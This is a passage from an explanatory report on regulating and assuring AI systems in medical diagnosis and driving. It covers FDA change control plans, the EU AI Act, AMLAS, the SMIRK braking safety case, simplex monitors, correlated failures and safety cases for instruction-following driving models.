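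The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers all three routes to market and recommends that a plan contain three parts.

1. A description of the modifications lists each change that the company intends to make.
2. A modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release each change. StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices, lists four topics for it to cover: data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. The company has to fix its acceptance criteria beforehand.
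3. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks. It also covers the effect on the device as a whole, as Jones Day (2024) notes.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a retinal classifier for use with one camera model in adults with diabetes. Under its plan, the company will retrain the network on more images from the same camera and extend it to a second camera with the same field of view and resolution.

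The protocol requires a separate test for each camera, with 300 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. These people come from clinics that supplied no training images, and specialists decide who has the disease without seeing the network's output. The developers have no access to the test images.

| Test | Pass mark | Original camera | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lower end of 95% interval | 82% | 86% (270 of 300 flagged) | 79% (252 of 300 flagged) |
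| Specificity, lower end of 95% interval | 87% | 89% (905 of 1,000 cleared) | 89% (910 of 1,000 cleared) |
| Lowest sensitivity in any listed patient group | 80% | 84% | 81% |

The company can release the retrained network for the original camera but not for the second one, where the measured sensitivity is 84% but the true figure could plausibly be below 82%. Across both cameras, the network flagged 522 of 600 cases. If the protocol had pooled them, the lower end of the interval would have been 84%, and both changes would have passed.

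The impact assessment for this plan would consider, for instance, whether training on images from the second camera could make the network worse on images from the first, and what happens if a clinic uses the wrong software version with its camera. The company could reduce that last risk by having the software check the camera model before it analyses an image.

After the failure, the company may retrain and try again, but each attempt gives an inadequate network another chance to pass by luck. If the true sensitivity is exactly 82%, a single version has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same patients is also a problem, because the developers gradually learn which changes suit that test set. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and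 specifies when the company must collect new test data.

Some changes would need a new application even if the network passed every test. Detecting glaucoma as well as diabetic eye disease would change the device's intended use. Screening children, or using a handheld camera with a narrower view, would fall outside the plan, which describes neither. The company also couldn't lower the 82% pass mark after seeing the results, because that mark is part of the plan the FDA agreed to. The guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios for less obvious cases (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

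The plan does not cover changes that other people make. The manufacturer of the breast screening network in the British study could have followed such a plan perfectly without noticing the effect of the upgrade to the mammography machines.

### The 2025 draft on the whole life cycle

The FDA addressed such problems in the draft mentioned above, issued on 7 January 2025, which covers AI devices from design to use in clinics. The FDA wants a description of each model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, but most of the evidence it asks for comes from tests and clinical studies.

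Validation data should generally come from different sites from the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Using different sites would make it harder for a network to pass by recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia network did. If clinicians' opinions are used as the correct answers, the company should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and how much they disagreed.

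FDA also distinguishes between a network that works alone and one that assists a doctor. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. A reader study can detect automation bias if it includes enough cases in which the software is wrong.

The company should report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, among other factors. If it makes a specific claim about a group, the study needs enough patients to support that claim statistically. Otherwise the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each group. This is a compromise, because measuring sensitivity precisely in every group could require a study many times larger. But a company that makes no claims about small groups can still sell a device for use on everyone,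 with little evidence about how well it works for some of those groups.

The draft acknowledges that tests before release may not control every risk, because patients, equipment and user behaviour change. A monitoring plan should therefore track the network's performance and possible causes of decline, and explain how the company will respond. For a PMA device, the FDA can make such a plan a condition of approval. For a De Novo device, it can make monitoring a special control that also binds later devices of the type. For a 510(k), it generally doesn't require a plan unless a special control already does.

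This gap is substantial because the great majority of AI devices reach the market through a 510(k). Their manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years, and a doctor who discovers it may not connect it with the software.

The draft was not final by early December 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, which the agency works through if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency then made it one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Two large trade associations argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. The final version's recommendations will not be binding, so companies will be able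 to meet the legal requirements in other ways.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, whose answers can vary from one use to the next. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about these devices before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

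That exchange would bring useful systems to patients sooner, and it makes sense for errors that clinics notice quickly, such as a surge in false alarms. It is riskier for missed disease, because clinics take much longer to notice a fall in sensitivity.

### Two European laws at once

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that analyses scans, and a separate regulation covers tests on samples such as blood. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess devices. The company submits its technical documents and a clinical evaluation, and must keep collecting evidence after release.

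The EU's AI Act adds requirements for *high-risk* systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices meet this test, because a notified body must assess them.

Some of the Act's requirements, such as risk management, overlap with device law, and companies can build them into their existing procedures. Others are more specific to AI. A company has to examine its training and test data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make users aware that they may rely on it too much.

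These high-risk requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Until then, a company can sell a diagnostic network in the EU without meeting them, as long as it complies with device law. The requirements apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometric systems.

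A company that has sold at least one unit of a device before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This keeps hospitals from suddenly losing working products, but it gives companies a reason to leave an old network unchanged. If retraining counts as a significant change, a company that improves its network this way will face a full assessment that competitors with unchanged networks avoid.

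For networks that do go through the assessment, the AI Act has a provision similar to the American change control plan. If the company specifies in the first assessment how a network will change as it continues to learn, those changes don't require a new assessment.

Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to medical devices only through device law, but the final compromise rejected this. Instead, the European Commission can waive specific AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework.

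The EU treats cars differently from medical devices. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products covered by vehicle approval law and certain other product laws, and the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to those laws over time. From August 2028, the maker of a diagnostic network will therefore have to comply with the AI Act itself, while the maker of a driving network will mainly have to comply with vehicle law.

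### No requirement for a proof

None of these standards, guidance documents or laws requires formal verification of a network. IEC 62304 and the FDA use "verification" broadly, for activities such as reviews and tests. Even where its draft discusses deliberate attacks on a network, the FDA asks, at a minimum, only that testers feed the software malformed inputs and try to break into it.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires companies to test them against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. That wording suits a sensitivity target better than a property that must hold for every input.

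A company could still offer a proof as supporting evidence. The FDA's draft recommends assessing, where the risk justifies it, how well a network performs when its inputs change in foreseeable ways. For a retinal classifier, a verifier could prove that the answer on each of 300 confirmed cases stays the same when the image's brightness changes by up to 10%. The company could add this proof to its change control plan as an acceptance criterion. The proof would not replace the sensitivity test, but the company could repeat it after every retraining without recruiting new patients.

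## How can proofs, tests and field data be combined in one safety argument?

The UN rules of June 2026 require a safety case for driverless cars. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, such as "this car hits the vehicle ahead less than once in 10,000 hours". *Evidence* is a trustworthy fact that bears on the claim, such as a proof, a test result or a record from the road. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, often through several smaller claims.

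### Adding up what a proof leaves open

The following-distance proofs in the section on driving hold only if the car measures the gap and the speeds within stated error limits and the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than assumed. Tests can show how often the measurement errors exceed their limits, and field data can show how often vehicles brake harder than assumed.

Suppose the measurements are outside their limits at most once in 100,000 hours, and the vehicle ahead brakes too hard at most twice in 100,000 hours. The car then hits the vehicle ahead at most three times in 100,000 hours. The two rates can be added however the failures are related, because failures that happen together only make the total smaller. The doubts about the estimates also add up, so if engineers have 97.5% confidence in each estimate, they can have at least 95% confidence that both are correct.

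A fuller case would add more conditions, such as that the brakes work and that the car runs the same software the proof covers. When field data show that an estimate was wrong, engineers can correct it without changing the proof. This works well for planning and control, but a pedestrian detector has no such proof, so its part of the case needs a different structure.

### Six stages for a learned component

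*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for building the machine-learning part of a safety argument. The method has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

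1. Scope: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. A cancer-screening network may have a lighter burden if a clinician independently checks its answers.
2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness, such as locating a person to within five pixels in every lighting condition the system will meet.
3. Data: they specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and divide them into sets for development, internal tests and final verification activities.
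4. Training: they record why they chose the type of network and its settings, and test it on the internal set.
5. Verification activities: people sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement on the final set, by testing, formal verification or both.
6. Deployment: engineers install the network, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use.

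A team that offers a proof in the fifth stage must also justify the specification it used. Hawkins and colleagues point out that even if a network provably tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06, a user learns little about how well it will work in rain.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given. A companion method from York, SACE, covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

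### SMIRK, an emergency braking system

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the network in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that they built for a driving simulator. They deliberately kept SMIRK's operational design domain easy, with a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

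When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data. If it does, and the object also satisfies a few common-sense rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Two hazards shaped the requirements. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something harmless. This *ghost braking* can be fatal, and the driver can't counteract it.

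All the images came from the simulator, which had eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scenarios. The developers trained the network on figures of two men and one woman, and on a cylinder. For the final tests, engineers from another company used three figures that were new to the network (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker), a cube and a pyramid.

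| Measure, per 100 images or sequences | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The network alone produced too many false detections, so the argument depends on the monitor. The monitor is an *autoencoder*, a second neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the object and SMIRK doesn't brake for it.

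The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. Within 80 m, false detections fell from 330 to 23, and the remaining 23 were real pedestrians whose position in the image the network had outlined badly. But the monitor also rejected 2,762 of the 151,976 pedestrians that the network had correctly detected, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, which raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The monitor can't find pedestrians that the network missed, because it only checks objects that the network has already accepted.

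Borg and colleagues then ran the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK always braked for pedestrians and never for shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away, and the car hit the pedestrian at 3 m/s in one and 16 m/s in the other. Both runs counted as passes because the test required SMIRK to start braking but not to avoid the collision.

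### Where the SMIRK argument is weakest

The independent testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but its monitor has a serious problem with one type of pedestrian. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the road worker. The monitor raised the miss rate for him from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the rate for the businesswoman hardly changed. None of the three figures in the training data was a road worker, so the monitor probably treated his clothes as a sign that he wasn't a person. Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result.

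All the extra misses were within 50 m, where braking is most urgent. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it permanently, so it cannot correct a wrong rejection when the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. There were too few simulated drives to expose the problem reliably. Eight of them involved the road worker, and if SMIRK failed in 4% of such encounters, it would still pass all eight about 72% of the time.

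In the fourth row of the table, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK's rate is 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but the conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement holds only if 3% is correct.

It's also unclear why 93% should be safe enough. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an illustrative example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in their simulator, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Even the most thorough tests can't justify the target, because they only show that the network reaches it.

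Finally, the simulator supplied both the training and test images. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contain only what they put there, so SMIRK has never had to tell a pedestrian from a deer, a road sign or a shadow. They intend SMIRK only for simulators. Its safety case is valuable because they published enough detail for others to find these faults.

### A small proved part around a large unproved one

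SMIRK's monitor is itself a neural network, so it needs testing as much as the network it checks. A simpler monitor can support a proof. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, known as the *simplex architecture*. A complicated controller normally runs the machine, but a simple, reliable controller takes over whenever the complicated one's next command could put the machine in a state where the simple one couldn't keep it safe.

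Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 m to stop. A large neural network outputs a command every tenth of a second, and the monitor calculates whether the car could still stop after carrying it out. If the obstacle is 40 m away and every command is to hold the speed, the monitor accepts the first three, which bring the car to 34 m from the obstacle. It rejects the fourth, which would leave only 32 m, and the fallback brakes the car to a stop with 0.7 m to spare.

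The monitor accepts only commands after which the car can still stop, so the proof has the same form as the one for control envelopes in the section on driving. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the fallback are correct, and these two parts may be a few dozen lines of ordinary code. They can replace the network every month without repeating the proof.

But the proof assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct position. If the monitor relies on the same camera network that failed to detect the obstacle, it will accept commands that lead to a collision. The monitor therefore needs a separate source of information, such as radar.

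Some monitors can use proofs about the network. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a method that groups similar training inputs with the same label and then proves that the network gives one label throughout a region around each group's centre. They suggest that these regions could serve as guards during use, with the system trusting the network inside a proved region and being more cautious elsewhere. This could work for networks with a few numerical inputs. For camera images, where verifiers can usually handle only small changes, most new inputs would probably fall outside every region.

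### Seconds in a car, days in a clinic

When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the human driver remains responsible. A driverless car needs its own fallback, available immediately. Braking to a stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds. Stopping in a motorway lane may cause a rear-end crash, and steering to the hard shoulder requires the car to locate the shoulder and check that it is clear.

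A diagnostic system can withhold its answer and refer the patient to a clinician, so false alarms are far more tolerable than in a car. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1.8% of retinal images, as SMIRK's did with pedestrians, a clinic that screens 10,000 people a year would refer 180 of them unnecessarily. In a car that processes ten images a second, the same rate would mean a false alarm about every six seconds. To limit unnecessary emergency stops to one per 1,000 hours, the monitor could wrongly trigger a stop on at most one image in 36 million.

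The same six stages can produce a safety case for retinal screening, but with different contents.

| Part of the case | SMIRK | Retinal screening |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Missed pedestrian, ghost braking | Missed disease, unnecessary referral |
| Source of right answers | The simulator | Grades agreed by specialists |
| Data | Eight figures and five shapes | Patients from several clinics, with each camera model in use |
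| Test of the whole system | Simulated drives | A trial in which clinicians keep the final decision |
| Monitor | Rejects unfamiliar objects | Rejects poor or unfamiliar images |
| Response to a rejection | No automatic braking | A new photograph, then a referral |

Each pedestrian's position in a simulator is known exactly, but specialists may disagree about a retinal diagnosis. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the reference diagnosis was one that specialists had agreed on through discussion, rather than a majority vote of three specialists. The retinal case therefore needs a separate argument that its reference diagnoses are right.

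A safety argument can base its targets on human performance. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a retinal system from the AI company DeepMind that sorts patients into four levels of urgency. In one comparison, the system classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist misclassed 20 that way. This result supports a claim about that type of error, but a full safety argument would also have to compare the other errors and count unnecessary referrals.

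*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in DeepMind's system, one network maps the tissues in a scan and a second bases its diagnosis on the map. Clinicians can inspect the map for mistakes, which provides another kind of evidence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians maps without the diagnoses to test whether they can interpret them.

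Engineers could prove the retinal system's patient-routing software correct more easily than any other part. They could prove that it never gives an all-clear to a patient whose image the monitor has rejected, whatever the diagnostic network returns. They would need field data to find out whether the referral then protects the patient. In the trial of young people with diabetes described earlier, most of those referred to an eye doctor were not examined.

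### Two checks that fail together

The earlier estimates for redundant sensors multiplied their failure rates, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. SMIRK's data show how far off these estimates can be if they don't. In the internal tests, the network missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians, or 0.14%. If a second network had the same miss rate and failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian in about two of every million images, or an expected 0.27 images in this test set.

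But 169 of the 191 misses were among just 778 images in which the edge of the picture cut off part of the pedestrian. The miss rate was 22% for these images and 0.016% for the rest. Now suppose the second network has the same two rates, and that the networks fail independently within each group. The expected number of joint misses is

778 × 0.217² + 134,361 × 0.00016² ≈ 37

This is 136 times as many as the simple multiplication predicts, although neither network influences the other. They fail together because the same images are hard for both. If they missed exactly the same images, the number would be 191, and the second network would add nothing.

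Without evidence about how often two checks fail together, the only safe assumption is that the pair is as good as the better check alone. Testers can get that evidence by running both checks on the same inputs, including many hard cases, and counting how often both fail. Engineers can also make joint failures rarer by using different sensors. Radar works without daylight, for example, but a parked van may hide a child from both radar and camera. Similarly, a network and a clinician may both miss tumours that are hard to see.

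### Doubt and confirmation bias

Critics say safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, as in the Nimrod aircraft example discussed in the section on vehicle standards. Chen and colleagues add that the usual safety case diagrams show an argument's structure but give little help in judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Large cases are expensive to maintain, and specialists from different fields may struggle to follow them.

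*Assurance 2.0*, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is the newer method mentioned there, in which authors search for objections to their own claims. They have to refute each objection, called a *defeater*, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater would be "the monitor rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data". Anyone investigating it would have compared the results for each figure and found the road worker.

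Assurance 2.0 also restricts each step of the argument to one of five kinds. A step can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, calculate a result or bring in evidence. Supporting statements, called *side claims*, explain why a step is valid. In SMIRK's safety argument, the step from "detects pedestrians" to "detects at least 93% of them" would have needed a side claim that 93% is enough.

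A more technical criticism is that most safety cases omit the probability that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose a car's safety case gives a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on each trip. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the failure rate would then be one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so finding it would help much more than collecting further evidence for the one-in-a-million figure.

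Assurance 2.0 allows for probabilities, but its stated aim is *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. This is a demanding standard for a car that meets new situations every day. Chen and colleagues say that measuring confidence, handling remaining doubts and avoiding confirmation bias are still problems in practice. They propose a checklist that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each phase of development. A checklist makes gaps less likely, but the people who fill it in may still have a stake in the result. An outside reviewer with access to the data would be a stronger safeguard.

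Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases assume engineers know what a system can do and that it stays the same after approval. Both assumptions can fail for large AI models, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may update it without the consent of the company using it. Lee and colleagues recommend linking claims to live measurements and revising the case as the system changes.

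### Driving models that take instructions

Some recent driving models combine vision, language and action. They take in camera images and an instruction such as "overtake the car in front", and return a driving command and an explanation in words. A passenger can ask such a model for something dangerous, and earlier safety cases don't cover that hazard.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable safety arguments. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it follows safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues split each claim into driving situations, such as waiting at an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. To do this, they extend the usual hazard analysis, which lists only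 what can go wrong, to include what should happen when an instruction is safe.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a single camera. The result is more a structure for a safety case than a demonstration that SimLingo is safe. Handling ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, conflicting sensor data and uncertainty is probably the hardest part, and they leave it for future work. The instruction "reverse" is safe on an empty driveway but dangerous if a child is behind the car, so the correct response depends on perception as well as language.

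A simple monitor on the car's movements can help here. If it detects the child, it can stop the car from reversing into them, whatever the passenger said and however the model interpreted it. It would not stop the car from obeying an instruction to drive past a stopped school bus on an empty road, because that breaks the law without bringing the car near an obstacle. To prevent that, engineers would have to add the school bus rule to the monitor, along with a reliable way to detect the bus and its signals.
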